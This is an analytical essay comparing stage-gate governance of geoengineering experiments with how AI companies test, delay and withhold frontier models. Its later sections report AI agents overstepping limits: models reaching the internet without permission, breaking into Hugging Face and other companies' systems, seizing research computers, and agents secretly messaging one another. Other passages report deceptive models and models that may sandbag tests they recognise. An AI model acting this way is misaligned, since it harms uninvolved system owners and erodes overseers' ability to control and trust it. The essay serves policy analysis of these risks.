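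Testers can't try out a model's attacks on real power stations, so they need substitutes. AISI first adapted public "capture the flag" contests, in which a player breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these stopped being enough because they were unrealistic and too simple, and gave little idea of how a model would cope with defenders watching the network. AISI moved on to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many computers where an attacker has to complete a long chain of steps.

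The results still need interpreting, as tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, compares the model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
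| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra is clearly the stronger model, but it did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and Sol's scores rose slightly with difficulty. The labels evidently do not match how difficult the challenges are for these models. The scores also do not settle whether Astra is Critical. Someone who equates the threshold with elite challenges would conclude that it is not, while someone else might find 39% on hard challenges alarming enough to conclude that it is.

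OpenAI tightened security on Astra in August without waiting for proof of the Critical level, because it could not rule that level out. The standard of proof can matter as much as the threshold. Even if two companies have published the same definition, one that waits until a test demonstrates the ability will act later than one that acts when its tests can no longer rule it out.

### Zero Energy

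On 1 December 2026, AISI published its hardest cyber test so far, a range called Zero Energy that imitates a company's network. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its designers considered likely attacks, had the security reviewed and did not deliberately leave a way in, so a model had to find a route that the testers had not planned.

GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in twelve out of twelve runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026).

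Measured against OpenAI's definition of Critical, the result is evidence that both models can attack a well-defended target without human help. It does not establish that they could break into many critical real-world systems, because it comes from only one network.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. No security staff were watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start. AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse, so the result does not show that a member of the public could do the same. Switching them off is the right choice for testing what a model can do, because a thief who stole the weights could remove the safeguards too. Finding out whether the safeguards work requires a separate test.

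Models have progressed very quickly on the ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, an earlier and much weaker AISI network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI then built harder ranges, and within eight months two models had solved the hardest of them. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) had already reported in July that models were becoming too capable for the benchmarks. Once a model succeeds every time, a test can establish only a minimum level of ability and cannot distinguish that model from a stronger one.

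### What a test can miss

A failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one. A model that breaks into a network has the ability to do so, but a model may fail because it lacks the ability or because the testers gave it poor tools, unhelpful instructions or too little time.

AISI also estimates the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the maximum allowed on The Last Ones, so these estimates may well understate what a determined user could achieve.

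At that pace, test results go out of date quickly. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of about 2.4 in six months, the longest interval between Anthropic's risk reports. A model well below a threshold in one report might therefore have a successor above it before the next.

Some models can also tell when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) gave models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model now well over a year old, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing.

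A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, though recognition alone does not prove that it will. Such a model could hide an ability by deliberately failing, or hide a bad tendency by behaving well until its release. A hidden tendency is probably harder to rule out, because testers can often draw out a hidden ability with further training, whereas good behaviour in a test looks the same whatever the reason for it. More realistic tests would help, but they cost more and take longer to build. Geoengineering researchers do not face this problem, because measuring sulphate droplets does not change how they scatter light.

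### Before the launch and after the training run

The forcing from SCoPEx can be calculated before the experiment because the calculation needs only a mass and a forcing per tonne. The team chooses the mass, and decades of work on volcanoes and aerosols provide a good enough value for the forcing per tonne. The forcing from cloud brightening is less predictable. Keith and colleagues could only estimate the local forcing from a single ship at between 5 and 50 W/m², so the experiment could fall on either side of the lower limit. A regulator could still use the higher figure and refuse permission before the experiment began.

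AI developers can calculate with similar ease how much computation they will use, and they can often predict fairly accurately how well a model will predict text. They can't tell from either number whether the model will be able to break into a company's network. Nobody has a formula for that with a known margin of error, let alone a margin of 1,000. Developers can get some warning by extrapolating from smaller models and testing a large one partway through training. But GPT-5.6 Sol's complete failure on Zero Energy would have been a poor guide to GPT-6 Astra's performance.

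Compute and capability thresholds for AI work best together. Regulators can use a compute threshold to decide which projects to watch before training begins, although compute is a crude guide to danger. Capability tests can then show which safeguards a particular model needs. But by the time a model can be tested, the company must already protect its weights from theft and control what staff do with them, even if it decides not to release the model. The strictest security therefore has to be ready before anyone knows whether the model requires it.

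## Approving research in stages

A threshold does little good unless somebody can hold a project there until it meets the conditions. Companies often pay for a new product in instalments and review the work before each payment. Each review point is a stage gate, where a project has to meet stated criteria before it receives money or permission for the next step. British research funders borrowed the idea for geoengineering in 2010, and Harvard University and ARIA later built their own versions. AI companies face comparable decisions before they train a model, before their staff use it and before they release it, but the company that wants to go ahead usually makes the decision itself.

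### A balloon, a hose and five criteria

SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) grew out of a 2010 workshop held by several UK research councils, the public bodies that fund much of British academic science. Most of the project was indoor work on which particles might reflect sunlight, how to deliver them and what effects they might have. The outdoor part was an engineering test. The team planned to pump water through a hose held up by a balloon, tethered at a height of about a kilometre, and watch how the equipment moved in the wind. *The Missing Pieces of Geoengineering Research Governance* (Lin 2016) puts the amount of water at 150 litres, about a bathful. The test would have blocked practically no sunlight.

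The research councils agreed to fund the project but held back the money for the outdoor test until the team had passed a review. As Jinnah and Dove describe it, there were five criteria, which amounted to the following:

1. The team had identified the risks of the test and could manage them.
2. The test complied with the relevant regulations.
3. The team had explained the project clearly to the public.
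4. The team had considered how people might later use the technology, and with what effects.
5. The team had engaged with the public and other interested groups.

The criteria came from responsible innovation, a framework that social scientists were still developing at the time. Under it, researchers should anticipate where their work might lead, question their own assumptions, discuss the work with people outside the project and change their plans in response. UK funders still use a version of it, including for field trials of carbon removal.

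Any outdoor trial would have to meet the safety and regulatory criteria. The other three required the team to consider the implications of the technology as well as the test. A kilometre of hose with water in it raises no concerns about future uses by itself, but a full-size version would have carried reflective particles to the stratosphere.

An aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, two social scientists and a member from civil society formed the panel that assessed the team's answers. The panel was separate from both the scientists who wanted to run the test and the research councils that funded it, and it could only advise. The councils made the decision and could enforce it because they controlled the money.

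In June 2011 the panel was satisfied about safety and regulation but wanted more work on the wider questions, and the research councils postponed the hose test that September. According to Lin, the review also included a workshop where selected members of the public discussed the test. Almost all participants in the public engagement work were willing to let the trial go ahead, but very few were comfortable with the idea of using stratospheric aerosols across the planet, which the trial might support.

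### Why the SPICE test never flew

Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol, the project's leader, cancelled the test in 2012, so the funders never had to refuse permission. Jinnah and Dove call the reasons complex and still debated. One was a patent application covering the kind of equipment SPICE was going to test. Lin writes that several of the project's researchers had filed it, whereas Jinnah and Dove mention only one member of the team. Watson said the team as a whole had learned of the application only a year into the project. Because of the application, critics could ask whether somebody hoped to make money from geoengineering.

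Lin gives more weight to another reason, that critics saw the test as a sign of growing commitment to deployment. A scientist can study how aerosols behave without planning to release any, but a machine that delivers them has only one obvious use. The Hands Off Mother Earth alliance, a network of campaign groups, had been making much the same argument in public.

None of the five criteria dealt directly with patents or financial interests. This is surprising, since a simple question about conflicts of interest at the start might have revealed the patent application early enough to deal with it. The review handled the fear of deployment better. The criteria on future uses and public engagement were designed to address that fear, and the panel had already told the team that its work on those questions was incomplete.

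### A committee for one Harvard experiment

SCoPEx, the Harvard balloon experiment, had no public funder standing over it in the way the research councils stood over SPICE. In 2019 Harvard appointed an outside advisory committee instead. The committee reviewed five areas:

- engineering and safety
- compliance with the law
- finances, including who was paying and whether anyone had a conflict of interest
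- scientific merit
- engagement with society

The financial review covered what the SPICE criteria had missed. But the committee worked out its procedure while the team was already preparing for the flight, so the scientists could not have known at the start what they would need to show. The committee also had no funding to withhold. It could make recommendations, but Harvard and the research team could in principle ignore them.

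In 2021, Harvard's researchers followed the committee's recommendation to suspend the equipment flight in Sweden, which the Saami Council, representing Indigenous people in the region, had opposed. The committee had no formal power to stop the flight, but Harvard had created it to show that the university took outside opinion seriously, and overruling its first major recommendation would have been embarrassing. A start-up with private investors might have found it easier to carry on.

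Harvard cancelled the experiment in 2024 without releasing any particles. In its final report, the committee warned that governing single experiments is a poor substitute for a common system. Under the SCoPEx model, each new team has to find its own reviewers, and the reviewers have to invent their own criteria. A committee attached to one project also can't easily judge whether the field needs that experiment, or what would happen if ten other teams wanted to do the same.

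Lin had made a similar argument in 2016. Most proposals for governing geoengineering research focused on the physical risks of individual projects and paid much less attention to lock-in, moral hazard and possible international conflict. Lin proposed a continuing assessment of the whole research programme, with public deliberation, which officials could use when deciding on particular experiments. Jinnah and Dove want governance that is public, proactive, standardised and centralised. The platform that AGU and its partners announced in 2026 goes some way towards this by including outside scientific review for teams that have no public agency to provide it, but its use is voluntary.

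### ARIA as both funder and gatekeeper

A British public funder, ARIA, again controls the money for outdoor work, through a £56.8 million programme. In May 2025 it announced 21 projects, five of which included plans for outdoor experiments. These five teams received funding, but before going outdoors each must publish an assessment of the environmental effects and consult local people. ARIA also requires the effects to be short-lived and reversible, and it rules out toxic materials. An oversight committee led by the climate scientist Piers Forster advises ARIA, which makes the final decision.

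The projects ARIA selected are cautious. The stratospheric project would send milligrams of mineral dust up on a balloon, expose it to the conditions there and bring it back without releasing any. Other teams planned to brighten clouds with sea spray, or to thicken Arctic ice by pumping seawater onto it. These limits deal well with physical risk. They do less to answer people who accept that a test is safe but object to its purpose, which was the main complaint about SPICE.

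ARIA's independence is also open to question. It designed the programme and chose the teams, so it has an interest in the programme producing results, yet it also decides whether the teams may proceed. The research councils had a similar conflict, because they held the workshop that produced SPICE. But Parliament exempted ARIA, unlike the councils, from the UK's freedom of information law, so outsiders depend more on what the agency and its committee choose to publish.

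ARIA also funds some studies of governance. It reports that 35 academics, policy experts, practitioners and civil society representatives took part in three crisis simulations, playing governments and other parties, and failed each time to agree on a framework for governing stratospheric aerosol injection. Agreeing on how to review small experiments might be easier, since less is at stake, and a single country could set up a review system without waiting for the others.

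### Three decisions inside an AI company

The earliest gate in AI comes before training. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed a training run by at least six weeks. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as people intend. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei also said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic chose both start dates. The EU requires companies to give notice of the largest training runs, but they do not need its permission to start.

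The next decision is whether staff may use the finished model. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The promise does not cover other internal uses, such as safety research.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer of a two-week wait per model generation absurdly small, like slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. If it takes six more generations to reach a dangerous level, as Häggström supposes for the sake of argument, the waits would add up to 84 days. The wait also differs from a stage gate, because nobody has to show that the model is safe to use for research when the two weeks end, though testers can make good use of that time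 and Anthropic could extend it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a company stopping a model before release. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

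The company tested a nearly finished product, disliked the results and gave up a planned release, which is how a stage gate is supposed to work. But neither deception nor straying from a task is among the three kinds of capability that OpenAI tracks in its Preparedness Framework, so a reader of that document could not have known beforehand what the model had to do to pass. Withholding a model from the public also does not in itself stop employees from using it.

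Decisions about internal use are becoming more important than decisions about release. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. If they are right, strict release decisions will leave the most dangerous models inside the companies, where outsiders have very little say over what happens to them.

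Company leaders normally make the final decision at all three points. The main exception is the European Commission's power over access to the EU market. Neither California nor New York requires a company to get approval before training, using or releasing a model.

### Evaluators with desks but no vote

Both companies have recently let outside evaluators work much more closely with them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, would have access similar to an employee's. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators could see this information and tell the public their conclusions. They should not own shares in the company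 or depend on it financially.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely state its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it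 published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

That is a useful safeguard, because readers at least know that something is missing. However, METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers would most want to see evidence of that kind, since another expert might reasonably have reached a different conclusion. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said of the access arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Outsiders can't repeat an analysis without knowing what went into it.

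The four organisations that OpenAI admitted in November are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. The evaluators' freedom will depend a good deal on how the company defines "confidential" and how long the delays last.

The harshest criticism of these arrangements came before Anthropic had announced its terms. In September, Gyges (2026) flatly rejected the idea that METR was a meaningful check on the company, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of them. Gyges pointed out that an accountant with close personal ties to a client would normally have to step aside. Gyges also argued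 that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had.

Amodei had cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks as a comparison. Those supervisors work for a public authority with legal powers over the bank, whereas METR is inside Anthropic because the company agreed to let it in. The October terms answer part of Gyges's criticism, since Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports and so cannot easily suppress unfavourable findings. But the terms do not let METR stop a training run or a release. The SPICE panel had no such power either, but it reported to funders who could withhold the money, while METR reports to the public and to the company it is evaluating.

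On 29 September 2026 the leading companies signed an accord at the White House, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. This accord is also voluntary, so a company could end the arrangement after an evaluation it disliked, though it would have to explain itself in public.

### Amodei's plan for government gates

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed writing the gates into law. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they licensed, would test the models, and every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators. The government could block any training run, internal use or release that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

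The plan also includes a longer version of Anthropic's wait. For 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. The wait is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without people taking part in the work or understanding it. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. If it did so whenever a company had failed to show adequate safety, the wait would become a stage gate.

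The wait by itself would have a modest effect, because researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day version by 37 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI's ability to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are similar, but both come from the same model, built by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so they don't independently confirm each other. By the same method, Anthropic's six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days,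 because the company's other research would continue.

The power to block a model could achieve much more, but an official would need grounds for using it. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process, so that decisions are not arbitrary or secret. Lifland doubts that officials could avoid contested judgements, because nobody can assess these risks well at present, but would still rather the government made them than let companies weigh their own risks and benefits. Lifland would go much further and pause AI research as soon as possible, while the United States tried to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

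Federal rules of this kind might shut out other forms of control, which Amodei tries to prevent. He says, in passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that states should remain free to go further in most areas and that a company that obeys the law should still be liable if it fails to take reasonable care. People harmed by a model could therefore still sue, even if the government had allowed its release.

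David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the largest companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. According to the reasoning VandeHei and Allen quote, assessments, audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a large company selling one family of models can absorb, but they would be unworkable for the many small, customised models that businesses are adopting.

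Fixed costs do favour large firms, and Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest. But Amodei's proposals are mostly about frontier models and the companies that train them. If Congress kept that focus and exempted smaller developers, as California did from its strictest duties, most of the businesses Sacks has in mind would avoid the cost. Sacks's objection becomes stronger if small models also turn out to be dangerous. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about models that people can download and alter. A law would have to cover those models to address the full risk, and that would impose the burden Sacks describes.

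CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reported in September that Sacks would leave the decisions with the companies and that he said the fears were "becoming a panic". Some of the companies disagree. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. This amounts to a stage gate, although somebody would have to define the thresholds and decide what counted as proof.

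### Who can stop a project, and who can object

| | Who reviews | Criteria set in advance | Who can stop the work | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | A panel of five | Yes, five | The research councils, by withholding money | More work and another review; the courts |
| SCoPEx | A committee appointed by Harvard | No, the committee wrote them during the project | Harvard and the research team | No formal route |
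| ARIA | A committee that advises ARIA | Yes, as general conditions | ARIA, by withholding money | The courts |
| AI companies | Staff and invited evaluators | Partly | The company | None for the public |
| Amodei's plan | Agencies or licensed testers | Still to be written | The government | Through the administrative process |

SPICE's review compares well with OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Its criteria were vague, but the team knew them in advance, and the research councils would not have lost revenue by saying no. At OpenAI, the people making the decision worked for the company that would bear the cost. They deserve credit for shelving it anyway, but a rival under more financial pressure might not do the same.

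The appeals process is the weakest part of nearly every scheme. A research team might want to appeal because it thinks reviewers treated it unfairly, and people living near an experiment might want to appeal because they think the funder should never have approved it. British courts can review the decisions of public bodies such as the research councils and ARIA, but they mostly consider whether the body acted lawfully and let the body judge whether an experiment is wise. Someone who thinks Anthropic or OpenAI was wrong to release a model can complain publicly, or perhaps sue after suffering harm. Amodei's administrative process would probably help companies more than the public unless the law also gave outsiders the right to challenge an approval.

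### Harmless tests and missing consent

There is a case for counting SPICE and SCoPEx as failures of governance. One team wanted to spray a bath's worth of water and the other to fly a balloon with nothing to release, and neither was allowed to test its equipment. If reviewers cannot get tests like these carried out, they have made it very hard for scientists to learn anything from outdoor experiments, including that a method is too dangerous or does not work. The public workshops on SPICE strengthen this case, since nearly everyone who took part would have let the test proceed.

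But the dispute was mainly about what might follow the physical tests. The same participants were uneasy about using stratospheric aerosols at all, and nobody had the authority to promise them that a successful test would not lead to that. Lin similarly attributes the wider opposition partly to distrust of the researchers and partly to a lack of control over what might come next. *Taking it outside* (Low, Baum and Sovacool, 2022) examined opposition to 21 early climate experiments, so these two projects were hardly isolated cases. The Alameda team tried avoiding the question, but that did not work either.

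The reviews of SPICE and SCoPEx therefore usefully exposed the lack of consent before anyone had spent much money or released any particles. But they had no way to move from postponing an experiment to approving it. The SPICE criteria required the team to engage with the public but did not specify how much engagement would be enough or what should happen if people remained divided. A funder could have dealt with this by approving only the water test and stating publicly that any release of particles would need a separate decision by a body with broader authority. That would have been fairly close to what the workshop participants said they wanted.

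AI reviewers have the opposite bias. They ask in detail what a model can do and whether it deceives people, and they have held back models that did badly. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results, and Anthropic delayed its training run to improve security and alignment. Reviewers seldom ask whether the public wants the work to continue. People might well accept a company using a new model to write ordinary software but object if it used the same model to design a more powerful successor. Anthropic's 14-day wait separates research on more capable models from other work, so the company already has a point at which it could ask the public.

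## The line between research and deployment

Anyone who approves work in stages has to be able to tell when a project moves from one stage to the next. In geoengineering, computer modelling and laboratory work put nothing into the environment. An outdoor experiment puts material or equipment into the open air, usually briefly and in small amounts. Deployment would mean releasing enough material, for long enough, to change the climate. The move outdoors is fairly visible, since officials can usually find out whether a balloon, for example, has been launched. SPICE's funders therefore held back only the money for the balloon, and ARIA sets extra conditions for its five outdoor teams.

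AI developers have no comparable line between research and deployment, because changing the settings can turn a test into ordinary use. In 2026, models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were testing got into outsiders' real systems. Lawyers disagree about whether European law exempts such tests as research.

### Where the outdoor line blurs

A very small outdoor geoengineering test is physically ordinary atmospheric science. Two teams could each release a kilogram of sulphate from a balloon and measure the effect on ozone, one to study the ozone layer for its own sake and the other to learn whether geoengineering would damage it. Their flights, instruments and data could be identical, but only the geoengineering team would be likely to meet protests.

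The line between a very large experiment and deployment is no clearer. Currie, in *Geoengineering Tensions*, compares the problem with medicine, where doctors eventually have to test a treatment on patients, even after laboratory work and animal trials. Scientists understand the basic physics of reflecting sunlight, but the climate is too large and complicated for a small experiment to show how all of it would respond. Currie cites Robock and colleagues for the most extreme view, their 2010 claim that only full deployment could test the technology. MacMynowski and colleagues replied in 2011 that a smaller test could still be informative.

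Natural variation could mask a weak cooling for decades, so scientists who wanted an answer sooner would have to cool the planet more. The ten-year test that Keith and colleagues considered in 2014 would have a forcing of 0.5 W/m², more than a fifth of the forcing from the carbon dioxide people have added since pre-industrial times. That is well short of full deployment, so Robock's claim that a test would require full deployment is probably too strong. But the test would affect the whole world for a decade, and a farmer whose rainfall changed could reasonably call it deployment even if its organisers called it an experiment because they wanted data from it.

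Critics also fear that research will slide into use even if each experiment is harmless. Supporters often defend the research as a precaution because it would give people a tested remedy if climate change became catastrophic. McKinnon replies in *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in?* that a precaution must not create a similar danger of its own. McKinnon borrows two conditions from the philosopher Henry Shue under which people must act against a danger whose exact probability is unknown. The possible loss must be massive, and it must be likely enough to take seriously because people understand how it would come about and the conditions for it are building up. Research might meet both conditions if it committed the world to deployment, since a war, sabotage or a natural disaster could then stop the injections suddenly.

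McKinnon treats whether research meets these conditions as an empirical question and does not ask for a moratorium. McKinnon demands instead that whoever governs the research be able to detect lock-in, and then slow the work or shut it down. No kind of research would be exempt in advance, including modelling and laboratory work. McKinnon also doubts that testing a technology makes it safe, because a ruthless government could do more harm with one that works.

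Parson and Keith object that some of these fears cannot be tested, because presuming that research causes the harm rules out the research that would show whether it does. They still think the slide is possible and want people to watch for it. McKinnon's version partly avoids the objection by allowing research to continue, but it depends on someone recognising lock-in in time to stop. Neither SPICE nor SCoPEx led even to its own outdoor test, so the record so far gives little support to the idea of an automatic slide, though that record is short and the projects were very small.

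### Rules that depend on purpose

A small release can look like ordinary science, so a rule that covers only geoengineering has to depend on the researcher's purpose. Parson and Keith argued in 2013 that this gives people a reason to hide it. A scientist who admits to studying geoengineering faces extra reviews and delays, while one who describes the same balloon flight as ozone research does not, and officials cannot tell the two apart by inspecting the balloon. The rule therefore burdens honest researchers and misses those who conceal their purpose, who most need oversight.

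Researchers who are open about their purpose may also harm their careers. Currie recounts that more than 50 non-governmental organisations signed a letter against SPICE, and argues that cancelling such a harmless test made the field look like a poor choice for scientists and their funders. Some of them will choose another subject as a result.

Purpose still matters. Opponents of SPICE worried about what the hose was for, and a rule that ignored purpose would have treated it only as a way of spraying water. Courts often infer intentions from conduct, and a geoengineering project usually leaves grant applications, patents and papers that can show its purpose.

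The parties to two treaties on dumping at sea, the London Convention and the London Protocol, tried to turn such evidence into a test. They were concerned with ocean fertilisation, in which people add iron or other nutrients to make plankton grow and absorb carbon. In 2008 they agreed that only legitimate scientific research should go ahead, and in 2010 they adopted a framework for recognising it:

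- The organisers design the project to add to scientific knowledge, and explain why no other method would answer their question.
- Economic interests do not influence the work, and nobody profits directly from it, although a patent may earn money later.
- Other scientists review the proposal.
- The organisers commit themselves to publishing the results.

A project that passes then needs a full environmental assessment. The iron-dust project off British Columbia would have failed, since its backers hoped to earn carbon credits and had avoided scientific review. But the 2008 and 2010 resolutions were not binding, so failure carried no international penalty. The parties adopted a binding amendment in 2013. According to Parson and Keith, it had still not come into force in 2024, and it names only ocean fertilisation, although a 2022 statement suggested extending it to marine cloud brightening.

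Most frontier AI work would fail the economic condition, and companies keep too much secret to satisfy the last one. The requirement to explain why no other method would do applies better to AI. A company that wants to test a model on the open internet could reasonably be required to explain why a test on a closed network would not give the same answer.

### Four ways out of an AI laboratory

A company that uses an unreleased model for its own AI research has not deployed it in the ordinary sense, since customers have no access and staff can shut it down. But the model may write code for products that people use, or help design its successor, so its work can affect outsiders who never use it. Shutting the model down later does not remove any flaws it introduced into that work. The company also gains from this use, so it resembles deployment more than a test does. Rules that apply only from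 release do not cover this use, and the company may never release the model.

Evaluating a model with internet access puts at risk anyone whose systems the model can reach. These people have not agreed to take part and may not know about the test. The company can stop the test as soon as it notices a problem, but stopping it does not make copied data private again.

In a limited release, the company chooses its customers. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme lets approved security teams use its models' hacking skills for defence. The customers have agreed to the arrangement, but a careless or dishonest one might attack the systems of people who have not. OpenAI can withdraw a customer's access at any time, but the customer would still know about any security flaws the model had already found.

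Publishing a model's weights could expose everyone to its risks, and the developer cannot reverse it, whereas particles in the stratosphere would fall out within a couple of years. After one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model, which worked because nobody else had the weights (OpenAI, 2026). The benefits of publication are also hard to take back. Hugging Face's staff used openly available models to investigate the break-in and did not need a competitor's permission.

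### Tests that reached real companies

The break-in at Hugging Face was the most serious incident that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use in order to measure the models' full ability. The models were not supposed to have direct internet access, but they found a way out and searched for the answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that OpenAI had described a separate incident the day before, in which an unreleased model left its test environment and posted on a public site.

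OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident back to training. In May the company was training several research models that it never meant to release. On 26 May an agent, a copy of a model working on a task by itself, accessed the internet without permission. Agents that were supposed to work separately had also begun leaving messages for one another. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at the time, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how extensive it was.

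OpenAI then restarted its evaluations. Within days the agents entered Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data, and they later gained full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm. The test's design probably made matters worse, because agents with no honest way to finish a task kept trying riskier methods. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages were among those 198.

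The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed. The instructions said there was no internet access, but the models had it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the tests. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed within about an hour. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

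Anthropic first described these as mostly operational failures, in which the models had reasonably mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It revised this view in September, after its researchers reran the models from various points in the records and changed the evidence the models saw. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The company now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the faulty setup. An internal research model had originally stopped by itself after concluding that its target was real, but it continued in most of the reruns, so the better outcome may have been luck. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January.

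Google and Meta had similar incidents, also in tests by Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, during an exercise whose fictional target shared its name with a real company. Google said the model stopped once it determined that the systems were real. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google also said that there had been no damage and that it did not consider the behaviour misalignment. Meta attributed its incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave a model internet access, in a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular said this was the same fault that Anthropic had already disclosed, and denied that the model had broken out of a closed environment.

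Google's verdict deserves some caution, because Anthropic's first explanation was just as reassuring. A model that stops in one run might not stop in the next, and Google's statement does not mention any reruns.

Sabin also cites a source who said that the AI companies and Irregular had never fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards. So whether a test was indoors depended on an understanding between two firms that had understood different things. But clear agreement would not have been enough in every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

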